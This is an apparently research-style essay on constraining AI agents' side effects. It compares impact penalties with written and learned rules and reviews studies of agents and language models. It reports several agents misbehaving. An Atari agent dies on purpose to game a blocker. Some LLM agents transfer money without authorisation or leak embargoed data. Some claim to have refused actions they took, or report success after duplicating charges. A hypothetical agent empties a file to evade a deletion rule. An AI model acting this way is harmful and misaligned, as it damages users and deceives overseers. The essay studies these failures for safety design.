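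Harmful actions often earn more reward than harmless ones. The route through the vase was shorter than the route around it, and deleting files frees disk space faster than backing them up first. If reward were unrelated to harm, the permitted action with the highest reward would be harmful only once in 451 cases, the same as with a random choice. Because the two are often related, a designer who measures accuracy on a random sample of actions learns little about what a maximiser will do.

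Wrongly forbidding a harmless action usually does less harm than wrongly allowing a harmful one. If the constraint forbids the two best harmless actions, the agent takes the third best and loses some reward. It therefore makes sense to accept many false alarms to avoid one missed harm, as long as the agent can still do its task.

### Interventions and the Atari blocker

A learning agent can exploit wrong labels without identifying them or planning to exploit them, because it tries actions and repeats the ones that earn reward. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports this happening.

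A person oversaw an agent for about four and a half hours as it learned to play a slowed-down Atari game. Whenever the agent chose an action the person considered catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent lost points. A program recorded each screen and action, and whether the person had stepped in. A neural network called the blocker learned to imitate these decisions, then replaced the person while the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The researchers set the blocker to stop an action even when its estimated risk was fairly low, accepting false alarms to miss fewer catastrophes.

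Nothing in an Atari game is really a catastrophe, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to count as one.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on the first level | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

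Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers attached it to other agents, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone. The rule it had to learn was very simple, because it depended only on the paddle's height.

In Road Runner, the agent has more ways to die and can also earn points by dying. If it dies at exactly the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. An early blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found a new one. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote, its pursuer, to kill it. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no blocker.

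The researchers assumed that this position fooled the blocker because it looked unlike the rest of the screen. When they checked the 20,000 training frames, they also found wrong labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the blocker, and deaths fell from about 2,000 to about 100 per million frames. The large drop suggests that the wrong labels mattered a great deal, although the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the unusual position.

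Labels from interventions are prone to error because any action the overseer doesn't stop counts as approved. If the overseer reacts a moment late or looks away, the program records a dangerous action as safe.

They also produce few examples of rare harms. Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as:

time = seconds per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took a person a little over four hours, at 0.8 seconds per frame and one attempt every 166 frames. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would have taken 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with dangerous ledges, a person would have to watch for at least a year. A blocker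 for the remaining harm is therefore harder to train when the agent is already fairly safe. The experiments also covered only catastrophes that a person can avert at the last moment, so the overseer never had to recognise a mistake whose effects would appear hundreds of frames later.

For comparison, the researchers trained agents that lost points for a catastrophe but had no blocker to stop them. These agents learned to avoid most catastrophes but kept causing some. In Pong, the agent learned about the penalty, which was larger than anything it could gain, but kept forgetting it. Even after it mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and three in ten. When the researchers stopped training and made the agent always choose its top-rated action, it no longer attempted any catastrophes. So correct labels were not enough to prevent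 catastrophes while the agent was still learning, and the blocker had to stay on.

Robot training has since moved more of the overseer's work to machines. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a learned agent that decides when to interrupt a robot, what correction to make and when to return control. The agent learns alongside the robot, and a person can still take over. An intervention indicates both that the robot's action was bad and that the replacement was better. An earlier method, RLIF, relies mainly on the first of these. It treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the person's correction doesn't have to be close to the best action.

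### Approvals, corrections and demonstrations

People can also give an agent feedback on side effects after it is in use. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, studied how an agent could turn such feedback into a penalty. In their standard example, a robot has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its model of the room includes everything it needs for the task but omits that the box dirties the rug.

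The robot collects feedback, trains a model to predict the penalty in situations it has no feedback about, and then makes a new plan. It keeps this learned penalty separate from the task reward, and the task comes first:

minimise the side-effect penalty over policies whose task value is at least (best task value − slack)

The slack is how much task performance the user will give up to avoid side effects. Suppose the direct route over the rug takes 10 minutes and the slack is 5 minutes. The robot will go around the rug if that takes 14 minutes, but will dirty the rug if the only way around takes 100. The user still has to choose the slack, but doesn't have to decide how many minutes a clean rug is worth, as a penalty weight would require.

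Putting the task first is reasonable for rugs, but Saisubramanian and colleagues say in their survey that it makes the method unsuitable for safety-critical harm. If somebody were asleep on the rug and the clean route took 100 minutes, the same rule would send the box over them, however severe the learned penalty.

The robot can avoid the rug only if its labels are right, and the 2020 paper found that different kinds of feedback introduce different biases. A lenient person who approves actions that do only slight damage teaches the robot that such damage is harmless. A strict person may teach it to avoid actions that most users would accept. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) treat tolerance as varying from user to user in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, so a label that was correct in one home may be wrong in another. If feedback arrives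 late, the robot may also connect a complaint with the wrong action.

The robot's description of the room can also cause errors. If it doesn't record where the rug is, the learning program can't distinguish a square with a rug from a bare one. It has to give both the same penalty, so one is wrong however good the feedback was. The 2022 paper also assumes that side effects appear immediately after the action, so labeling damage that shows up a week later would need another method.

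Labels can be wrong even when the person giving feedback never makes a mistake. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) assumes that feedback is immediate and accurate, and describes how a robot turns several kinds of feedback into labels. In its main example, breaking a vase on a carpet is mild damage and breaking one on a hard floor is severe.

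| Feedback | How the robot labels actions | Wrong labels that can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | An action the person rejects counts as severe | Mild damage counts as severe |
| Correction | Every action except the person's replacement counts as severe | Other safe actions count as severe; if every action does damage, the least harmful one counts as harmless |
| Ranking | The safer of two actions counts as harmless and the other as severe | If both are safe, one counts as severe; if both are harmful, one counts as harmless |
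| Demonstration | Any action that differs from the person's counts as severe | A safe alternative counts as severe |
| Gaze | An action counts as harmless if its outcome matches where the person looks | Damage may count as harmless if the person is watching it |

Asking the person to state how bad an action is fixes the first error but takes more effort. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 actions are harmful. If the robot asks the person to rank random pairs of these actions, both are harmless in about 81% of the pairs, and each of these comparisons marks a harmless action as severe. Both are harmful in about 1% of the pairs, so 1,000 comparisons would label a harmful action harmless about ten times, even if the person answers every question as well as the format allows.

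Anand and Saisubramanian's robot therefore changes the format as it learns. It groups similar situations and asks more questions in the groups where its earlier predictions turned out to be wrong. It chooses the format with the highest score:

score = chance of an answer ÷ (gap × cost) + a bonus for formats it has rarely used

The cost is the person's time and effort. The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the labels the robot has collected and the labels its model now predicts. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A small gap means the model has learned from the feedback it was given. Anand and Saisubramanian report that this approach learned efficiently in four simulated settings.

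The gap doesn't measure whether the collected labels are right. If the answer to a ranking question leads to a harmful action being labelled harmless, and the model learns this label, the gap is small and the format scores well. A later answer in another format could reveal the error, but only if the robot asks about the same kind of action again. The robot also starts by assuming that none of its actions has side effects, so it keeps treating an action as harmless if it never asks about it and has no similar case to learn from.

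The 2022 paper includes an alternative that doesn't depend on the robot's labels. The robot shows a person samples of what it plans to do, and the person makes small changes to the surroundings, such as rolling up the rug. This can prevent damage that no choice of route would avoid. But the person has to predict from a few samples where the robot will go, and has to be free to rearrange the surroundings.

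### The state in which people left the world

The state of a room already contains some evidence about what people mind, and an agent can use it before it acts or asks anything. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed a way to do this. As Saisubramanian and colleagues explain, the method assumes that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit their preferences. For each set of preferences a person might have, the agent works out how likely that person would have been to leave the room as it is now:

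probability of the preferences, given the state ∝ probability of the state, given the preferences × prior probability of the preferences

An unbroken vase can be strong evidence that somebody cares about it. Suppose a person has crossed a room 20 times and the vase in the middle is still whole. If they didn't care about the vase, each crossing would have had a 20% chance of breaking it, so it would have survived all 20 with a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. If they did care, they would have walked around it and it would almost certainly be whole. An agent that initially thought the two equally likely should now be about 99% sure that the person cares.

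An agent that infers people's preferences from the state of a room learns nothing from an intact vase if nobody has ever entered, because the vase would be intact whether or not people cared about it. The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues accordingly lists the method as suited to side effects that are frequent, irreversible and certain to follow from the action. People rarely empty a fire extinguisher whether or not they want it full, so a full one is weak evidence that they do.

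Learned constraints come to hold wrong values because people don't choose everything about the state they leave behind. Someone may dislike a stain on the carpet but have no time to clean it. If the program underestimates the effort of cleaning, it will infer that the person doesn't mind the stain, or even wants it there. A window broken by a previous tenant could lead to the same mistake.

The method shares a weakness with the starting-state baseline, which gave an agent a reason to take a customer's sushi. Both rely on the state of the world when the agent starts work, which people may be about to change. Suppose an agent starts work in a supermarket just before it opens. Staff have clearly put effort into filling the shelves, so the agent infers that people want full shelves, which gives it a reason to stop customers from taking anything. It can't tell from a single snapshot that the staff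 filled the shelves so that customers could empty them.

### Moral judgements in text

Written judgements can cover far more situations than one room or one overseer can. Two projects from 2021, now mainly of historical interest, tried to turn such judgements into a general moral sense.

Jiminy Cricket, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is a set of 25 text adventure games with labels for morally good and bad actions. The researchers gave an agent an artificial conscience, a language model trained on people's moral judgments of short written scenarios. If the conscience rated an action as probably wrong, the program subtracted a fixed amount from the action's estimated value. The agent behaved less immorally without doing worse in the games. But the conscience answered only about 63% of a deliberately difficult set of test questions correctly.

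Delphi, from the Allen Institute for AI, gave a moral verdict on any situation a user typed in. Its developers trained it on about 1.7 million human judgements and reported an accuracy of up to 92.1%. At that accuracy, if the errors were spread evenly, about eight of the 100 harmful actions in the earlier example would pass as harmless. Users soon found that small changes in wording could reverse a verdict. Delphi sometimes approved an atrocity when the user added that it would make everybody happy.

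An agent that can choose how to describe its own actions could exploit a constraint's sensitivity to wording without intending to deceive anyone, by repeating whatever wording got through. Even without rewording, the label can be wrong because it is based on a description of the act, which may omit relevant facts. For example, "Take the lantern" sounds harmless unless the text mentions that the lantern is somebody's only light.

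Zeerak Talat and colleagues argued that a system trained on many people's opinions records what those people think and can't establish what is right, and that averaging the opinions hides disagreement. This objection is strongest against a system that claims to give moral answers. A constraint on side effects only has to predict what the people affected would mind, but it still fails them if their views differ from those of the people who labeled the training data.

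### Judgement and action in language models

Current language models can explain why deleting someone's only copy of a file is harmful. But an agent that can do this may still delete the file, and it can go wrong at three points:

- It may not know a relevant fact, such as that the file has no backup.
- It may know the facts and judge wrongly that deletion is acceptable.
- It may judge correctly and delete the file anyway.

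More information helps an agent only when it lacks facts, and better labels help only when it judges wrongly. An agent that judges correctly but acts against that judgement needs something that makes its judgement guide its actions.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) isolated this last failure in *Says Block, Still Acts*. They gave three language models scenarios from a simulated workplace in which a tool call was possible but broke a stated policy, for example because the recipient wasn't authorized to receive the data. In one version, the model had to say whether to allow or block the call. In the other, it had to choose its next action from several tool calls, including the forbidden one. They measured each model's preference by the probability it gave to each option.

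They counted how often each model judged the call correctly but still preferred to make it, in 60 scenarios of kinds they had kept out of their analysis until then:

| Model | Correct judgement, forbidden action preferred |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 60 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 35 of 60 |
| Gemma3-27B | 60 of 60 |

The models kept much of their information about danger when they switched from judging to acting, which is evidence against the explanation that they lose track of it. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside a model, to tell safe calls from unsafe ones while the model was judging. They then applied the same probe while the model was choosing an action. Its best scores were 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

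The researchers then changed those internal numbers directly. One change pushed the model's verdict towards "block". Another, calculated from the choice of action, pushed the model away from the forbidden call. At the standard strength, the first change had at most 3.6% as much effect on the action as the second. The gap remained when judgement and action were part of the same text. When a "block" verdict was already written, strengthening the internal state behind it affected the later choice no more than a random change did.

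A "block" message from outside the model did strongly shift its choice in all three models. This suggests that a written verdict acts as new input, while the internal state that produced the verdict has little direct influence. If an agent already internally recognises a problem, a separate check that shows it the verdict may therefore help more than better recognition would. A check that stops the call, as the Atari blocker did, doesn't depend on the model's preference.

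These were moderate-sized open models from 2025, and they chose from a fixed list without carrying out a task, so the counts don't show how often a leading agent acts against its own judgement. "Unsafe" meant only that the call broke the stated policy.

### Refusing too late

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 larger models, including the leading ones of spring 2026, on complete tasks in simulated software environments. The test has 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other is identical except for one change that gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or contradictory records. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that chooses at random whether to act has an expected score of at most 25%.

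Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. The average score was 45.7%. On average, models got 80.6% of tasks right when they should have acted, but only 59.1% when they should have held back. Within a pair, a model that completed the task requiring action was no more likely to hold back correctly on the other, and if anything slightly less likely.

Liu and colleagues sorted the runs in which the agent should have held back by what it did and what it told the user:

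| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent held back and said so | 59.9% |
| It held back but didn't refuse or ask | 17.8% |
| It went ahead and didn't refuse | 19.7% |
| It went ahead and then claimed to have refused | 2.6% |

The last outcome is rare but especially harmful, because the model tells the user that nothing happened when something did. Some models did this more often than others. In tasks that involved changing something, GPT-5.1 did it in 10.1% of the runs in which it should have held back, and GPT-5.2 in 8.6%. In one task, seven models left the traveller without a flight because they cancelled it before pointing out, correctly, that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

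An agent that cancels first and finds the contradiction afterwards hadn't made the relevant judgement when it acted. Other failures were more like those in *Says Block, Still Acts*. GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and under embargo, then gave the user the protected content. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required check was missing, then transferred $500 without authorisation.

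When the reason to stop appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had shown it to the agent, so missing information doesn't explain those failures. The agent may have wrongly decided that the reason didn't matter, or it may have recognized that it should stop but continued anyway. The figure doesn't separate these two cases.

The risk of lasting damage didn't make the models noticeably more cautious. They refused 63.0% of the tasks that would change something and 62.0% of the tasks that only asked for information. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer that they should have refused or queried, and the attempts failed only because the simulated account had too little money.

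Newer models are not reliably better at holding back. On tasks where the models should have refused or asked, Claude improved by 13 percentage points between generations and Gemini by 22. The GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got worse at holding back, though they got better at acting.

### Habits that don't transfer to new tools

Training can teach a model to follow a stated rule, but the model may learn to follow it in fewer situations than the designer intended. *Small agents should know what their tools do* reports a test with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Its instructions included a rule to ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible, such as deleting an event, sending an email or paying. On 498 office tasks, the model initially made 94 irreversible tool calls without confirmation. Training it on examples of correct behaviour with the same office tools reduced that number to zero.

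They then gave it 547 tasks in an online shop, with the same instructions but tools it had never seen. The untrained model made 7 calls to pay, cancel or refund something without confirmation. After the two main versions of the training, it made 24 and 37 such calls, even though it completed more of the tasks. In the 28 tasks that involved buying an item, the trained models paid without asking in 13 to 19, and they paid again if the user objected to the wording of the answer. Unconfirmed calls also rose in three other small models, from 1 to 45, from 2 to 6 and from 2 to 39.

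The model probably learned to ask before using particular office tools rather than before taking irreversible actions in general. The researchers tried to correct this by adding each tool's effect to its description and varying the tools' names during training. Unconfirmed calls fell only from 24 to 19, which could be due to chance. Missing descriptions were therefore probably not the main problem, but the test can't show whether the model misjudged the new tools or identified the danger and used them anyway.

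Other kinds of training also had drawbacks. When the researchers also taught the model to decline requests that its tools couldn't meet, unconfirmed calls in the shop rose to 64. Training on pairs of good and bad actions reduced them to 5, but the model then completed only 67.1% of the shop tasks, while a model given the same amount of further training on good examples alone completed 83.7%.

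## Do the two methods fail in the same cases?

A designer gains little from adding a common-sense constraint to an impact penalty if both let the same harm through. In the single task worked through here, with invented numbers, the two methods sometimes make the same mistakes, even though they work very differently, and sometimes make different ones.

### One server, six cases

An agent manages a server with 1,000 files and earns 10 points for freeing 50 GB. It can delete either 400 useless logs or one large, irreplaceable dataset. The penalty weight λ is 10, and d is the share of the files permanently lost.

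Deleting the logs gives a d of 0.4 and a penalty of 4, so the agent scores 6. Deleting the dataset gives a d of 0.001 and a penalty of 0.01, so it scores 9.99. Both plans would score 10 without the penalty, so the penalty is the agent's only reason to prefer deleting the dataset, as it was with the poison at the chemical plant. Raising λ makes this worse. When λ is above 25, the penalty for deleting the logs exceeds the task's reward, but the penalty for deleting the dataset doesn't exceed it until λ passes 10,000.

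Other value-free measures don't protect the dataset. If d counts gigabytes, both plans have the same penalty and the agent has no reason to prefer either. With γ = 1, relative reachability gives a d of 0.5 for losing one file and almost 1 for losing 400, so the agent scores 5 for deleting the dataset and close to 0 for deleting the logs.

If the dataset is in the research folder, a written rule against deleting anything there solves the problem, and the agent deletes the logs and scores 10. But if a researcher saved the dataset somewhere else, the rule doesn't cover it. Both plans then score 10, and an agent that prefers quick plans will delete the dataset, which is one file, rather than the 400 logs.

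Four more cases change the situation slightly:

- An unlisted folder holds 600 customer records, and one command would delete them all and free 50 GB. The penalty for this is 6, which leaves a score of 4, so the penalized agent prefers the logs. The rule doesn't protect the records.
- A colleague deletes 200 of her own old drafts while the agent works. With the starting state as the baseline, her deletions cost the agent 2 points, and it can avoid losing them by locking her files. With an inaction baseline it leaves her alone. So does an agent with the rule, which restricts only what the agent itself deletes.
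- The dataset is in the research folder, and the agent believes that last night's backup copied it. In fact the backup failed. The agent predicts that nothing will be lost for good, so d is 0 and deleting the dataset scores 10. A rule that protects only files without a backup lets this through as well.
- There is no dataset, and the 400 useless logs are in the research folder. The penalized agent deletes them and scores 6. The rule forbids this, so the disk stays full.

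| Case | With the penalty only | With the rule only |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset in the research folder | Deletes the dataset | Deletes the logs |
| Dataset in an unlisted folder | Deletes the dataset | Deletes the dataset if that is quicker |
| Customer records in an unlisted folder | Deletes the logs | Deletes the records if that is quicker |
| Colleague deleting her own files | Stops her if the baseline is the starting state | Leaves her alone |
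| False belief in a backup | Deletes the dataset | Deletes the dataset if the rule exempts files with a backup |
| Useless logs in the research folder | Deletes the logs | Frees no space |

The penalty misses harm that is small by its own measure, while the rule covers only harm that someone foresaw. The penalty easily catches harm to six hundred customer records because there are so many. Harm to one dataset in the wrong folder is both small by that measure and unforeseen, so neither method prevents it.

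The wording of the rule changes some of these results. A rule that every file in the research folder must still exist is a condition on the world, so, like whitelisting, it would give the agent a reason to stop the colleague if her drafts were in that folder. A rule with no exemption for backups would protect the dataset even when the agent was wrong about the backup, but it would also stop the agent from deleting files that did have copies.

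A learned constraint might do better with the unlisted folder. A program trained on people's judgements about files could recognise a dataset from its contents or name wherever the researcher had put it. But if she had named it "temp_old_3", the program might wrongly label it as rubbish, whereas the list didn't cover it at all.

### Causes, visibility and repair

The penalty goes wrong because of general choices that affect every case. If d counts files, for example, it will undervalue a single precious file on any server. But a rule that leaves out a folder may be wrong on only one server, and the same rule may be complete on the next.

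People notice failures that obstruct their work much sooner than harm that the methods miss. When the rule blocks useful work, somebody complains that the disk is still full. When the agent locks a colleague's files, she finds out as soon as she tries to delete one. But a supervisor who checked the agent's runs in order of measured impact would get to the lost dataset almost last, because its penalty was only 0.01. A supervisor who checked for blocked actions would find nothing, because the agent never triggered the rule. Under either method, people learn about the loss when somebody tries to open the dataset.

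The rule is easy to repair, since someone can add the missing folder without changing anything else. But this protects only that folder, and the person who adds it has often learned about the gap by losing something.

Repairing the penalty takes more work. Suppose the designer counts the dataset as 1,000 ordinary files. The total weight is now 1,999, so deleting the dataset gives a d of about 0.5 and a score of 5, while deleting the logs gives a d of about 0.2 and a score of 8. The agent correctly deletes the logs. But the penalty for deleting any 400 ordinary files has also fallen from 4 to 2, so the designer has to check whether λ is still high enough for everything else. A designer who knew which file was the dataset could instead have protected it with one line in the rule.

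Neither repair corrects the false belief about the backup. The agent would have to check whether the backup worked, for instance by restoring the file from it before deleting the original.

### Turner's argument for a value-free measure

Once the designer has given the dataset extra weight, the penalty and the rule rely on the same information. If nobody had told the designer about the dataset, both would have missed it.

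Alexander Turner made a general argument against this kind of dependence in his list of criteria for a good impact measure. He reasoned that impact measures are useful to the extent that we expect to fail at giving machines human values. A measure that relies heavily on learned values will fail when the learning fails, and its error will be at least as large as the error in its account of people's preferences. To avoid this shared failure, he required the measure to be free of values.

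He also gave a practical reason. If someone built a reliable measure of bad change that also showed which changes were good, an agent could maximize its opposite and would already be aligned with human values. Building the measure would therefore be as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

Turner no longer endorses this way of grading impact measures. His disclaimer covers the whole list and includes no objection to this particular argument, which can still be judged on its merits.

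Rohin Shah responded that Turner's own method, attainable utility preservation, has the weakness Turner had warned about, to the extent that it takes account of human values through people's power to switch the agent off. Turner replied that the method does not require learned values as an input.

Turner's reply is correct, but the server example shows that a method can share a weakness with a rule even without such an input. People switch off an agent only for harm they know about or will learn about. If nobody remembers that the dataset exists, nobody will switch the agent off for deleting it, and nobody will have written a rule to protect it either.

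Keeping values out of the measure also has a drawback, because the value-free penalty made the agent prefer the dataset. Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on how often each method fails and how often both fail in the same cases.

### The chance that both miss

Let p be the share of harmful cases that the penalty lets through, and q the share that the constraint lets through. The share that both let through is:

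chance that both miss = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two methods' failures. It is 0 if the methods fail independently, and it rises as they miss the same cases more often. The formula is the definition of correlation, rearranged.

Suppose the penalty misses 10% of harmful cases (p = 0.1) and the constraint misses 20% (q = 0.2). The square root is then 0.12. If the failures are independent, both methods miss 2% of harmful cases. If the correlation ρ is 0.5, both miss 8%. The constraint still catches 80% of harmful cases overall, but only 20% of those the penalty misses, where it is needed.

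With these values of p and q, ρ can't exceed about 0.67. At that point the constraint misses everything the penalty misses, and the chance that both miss is 10%, the same as for the penalty alone.

The formula also shows what Turner's argument requires. Suppose a designer adds information about values to the penalty, so that it misses only 10% of harmful cases, but ρ is 0.5 because the constraint uses the same information. Then 8% of harmful cases get past both methods. A cruder, value-free penalty might miss 30%, but if its failures were independent of the constraint's, only 6% would get past both. The cruder penalty therefore gives better protection in combination, even though it fails three times as often. If sharing the information raised ρ to only 0.25, 5% would get past both the improved penalty and the constraint, and the designer should prefer the improved penalty. The two designs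 are equally good when the improved penalty's ρ is one third.

To estimate ρ, a researcher would have to run both methods on the same harmful cases and count the cases that both miss, because p and q alone don't determine ρ. Software engineers faced a similar question in the 1980s, and two of them counted the failures that different programs shared.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming is meant to make software more reliable. Several people write the same program separately, all the versions are run, and the majority answer is used. The Airbus A310 used a simpler form, with two programs controlling its slats and flaps and an automatic disconnection if their outputs differed. The expected gain in reliability depends on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

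Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, nine in Virginia and 18 at Irvine in California, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

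Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. The published statistics imply that independent failures would have produced about 126 tests with multiple failures, a tenth as many.

The dependence between two programs could be strong. A program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from Irvine failed 936, including all 323 that the Virginia program failed. If they had failed independently, they would probably not have failed any test together. For this pair, ρ is about 0.59, the highest value possible given their failure rates.

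The shared mistakes came mainly from how people think about the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means they do. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes individual slips and leaves shared misunderstandings.

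The two methods can tend to fail together because some cases are hard for both, even if the methods have nothing else in common. Suppose a tenth of harmful cases are hard. The penalty misses 55% of the hard cases and 5% of the rest, and the constraint misses 65% and 15%. Overall, the penalty misses 10% of harmful cases and the constraint misses 20%. Even if their failures are independent within each group, both methods miss 4.25% of harmful cases, more than twice the 2% expected if their failures were independent overall.

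The experiment was controversial. Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some supporters of N-version programming had made inaccurate statements about their work. Butler and Finelli went further than the original result and argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independent failures at the reliability that life-critical software needs. Cai, Lyu and Vouk wrote in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* that the correlation of faults was still debated.

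Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and they did not conclude that the method was useless. It is even less certain how far the result extends to a penalty and a rule, which differ from each other much more than two programs written to the same specification. The experiment does show that having different people work separately is not enough to establish independence.

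The question has become practical again because language models can now write many versions of a program at little cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with this. A designer could likewise have one copy of a language model write the rules and another estimate impact. The two copies would have much more in common than students at two universities, so they may be more likely to make the same mistakes.

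### Duplicate charges and late requests

An agent's false belief about the world can defeat both the penalty and the rule, as with the failed backup. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studies a common false belief of this sort. An agent tells a service to charge a customer, but the request times out, and the charge may or may not have gone through. If the agent tries again, it may charge the customer twice, and if it gives up, the customer may never be charged.

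Li tested nine recent models on simulated services for billing, email, social media and similar work, in 25,930 runs that included several kinds of fault. The models had instructions to make every action happen exactly once. A program graded each run against a complete record of which actions had taken effect, which the models could not see.

When the action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. They checked, saw the result and stopped. When the request was still on its way, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. They checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and both requests took effect. In a third kind of fault, the network delivered one request twice without reporting an error, and 74% of these models' runs ended with a duplicate.

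Li also added a guard outside the model that checked for the effect of an earlier request before letting the agent repeat it. In a test with four models, the guard eliminated duplicates when only the reply was lost. It didn't help with late requests, where 68% of runs had a duplicate with the guard and 61% without it. When requests were delivered twice, 74% of runs had a duplicate with or without the guard. The guard failed in these two cases because it relied on the same incomplete evidence as the agent.

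Li proved that this problem affects any method that relies on checking. The proof compares a world in which the request has vanished with one in which it will arrive late. Until the request arrives, every check gives the same result in both worlds. An agent that always finishes the task in the first world must eventually resend the request. If the original is late enough in the second world, the agent will therefore resend it there too and create a duplicate.

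Li did not test an impact penalty, but the proof covers any agent that acts only on what it observes. An agent that believes the first charge failed will predict that a second attempt leaves the customer with one charge, so d shows no excess impact. It will also conclude that a second attempt obeys a rule against charging anyone twice. A very high λ or a very strict rule could stop it from trying again, but then the task stays undone whenever the first request really was lost.

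Agents can do worse with a misleading check than with no check. In some of the simulated services, the agents could not see whether an action had taken effect. When a faulty action had in fact gone through in these services, the strongest models asked a human operator in 87% of the runs and duplicated 13% of the actions. Where they could check, they usually relied on the result and duplicated 28% to 31% of the actions that had no protection against repetition.

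Waiting before the check helped only when Li's guard could wait long enough. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave the right result in 99% of runs, but with delays from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84%. Changing the services worked much better. If each request carries a unique key, the service can detect a repeat and ignore it. When every service that needed such keys accepted them, duplicates from late requests fell from 61% to 9%, and duplicates from double delivery fell from 74% to 7%, without any guard. The agent's beliefs about the first request were no more accurate than before, but its mistakes led to fewer duplicates.

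The agents' own reports gave little warning. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### Emptied files and public copies

The penalty and the rule can also fail together when both are defined in the same terms. On the server, d counts lost files and the rule forbids deleting files. If the agent empties the dataset's file, which is also how it got around the rule about tape copies, no file is lost, so d is 0 and the agent has broken no rule.

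The designer could change both methods so that they apply to the contents of files. The agent might then move the dataset to a free public website. This frees 50 GB on the server and leaves the contents unchanged, so d is again 0 and a rule against destroying research data allows the move. If the dataset contains medical records, publishing it may be worse than deleting it. Each change to the description protects against the last failure, but if the designer makes the same change to both methods, they still miss the same failures.

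It would be better to use different descriptions on purpose. The penalty could count lost contents while the rule restricted where files may go. The penalty would then catch the emptied file, and the rule would catch the public copy. Knight and Leveson similarly doubted that leaving diversity to chance would be effective in software. They pointed out that hardware engineers study how parts fail together and then change their designs to prevent it.

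### A search for the overlap

The joint failure formula gives the chance that both methods miss a randomly picked harmful case, and Knight and Leveson's experiment did use random test cases. But an agent that maximizes reward does not pick its plans at random. It can settle on a single plan that both methods miss, just as it can settle on a single mislabelled action.

Suppose the agent has 100 harmful plans to choose from, and all of them would earn more than any harmless plan if nothing stopped them. If both methods miss 2% of harmful plans and each plan is a separate chance, the probability that at least one gets through is:

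1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

With a joint rate of 8%, the probability is above 0.999. So if the penalty and the constraint fail independently, the average risk falls by three quarters, but combining them barely protects against an agent that can search all 100 plans. The probability drops below 5% only if the two methods together miss no more than about one harmful plan in 2,000.

The calculation overstates the danger from an agent that considers only a few plans, or whose harmful plans mostly earn less than its harmless ones. It understates the danger if there are many more than 100.

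A maximizer's search also weakens Turner's argument for separate points of failure. When the two methods fail for different reasons, fewer plans get past both, but the maximizer can still cause harm if even one of those plans is harmful and has a high reward.

### A written rule and a gate

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares a written rule with a control that checks only whether an action is irreversible. In each of its 365 tasks, an agent has completed or taken over correct work and is then falsely told that the work caused a problem. Nothing the agent can access would settle whether the claim is true, so it should leave the work as it is and ask for evidence.

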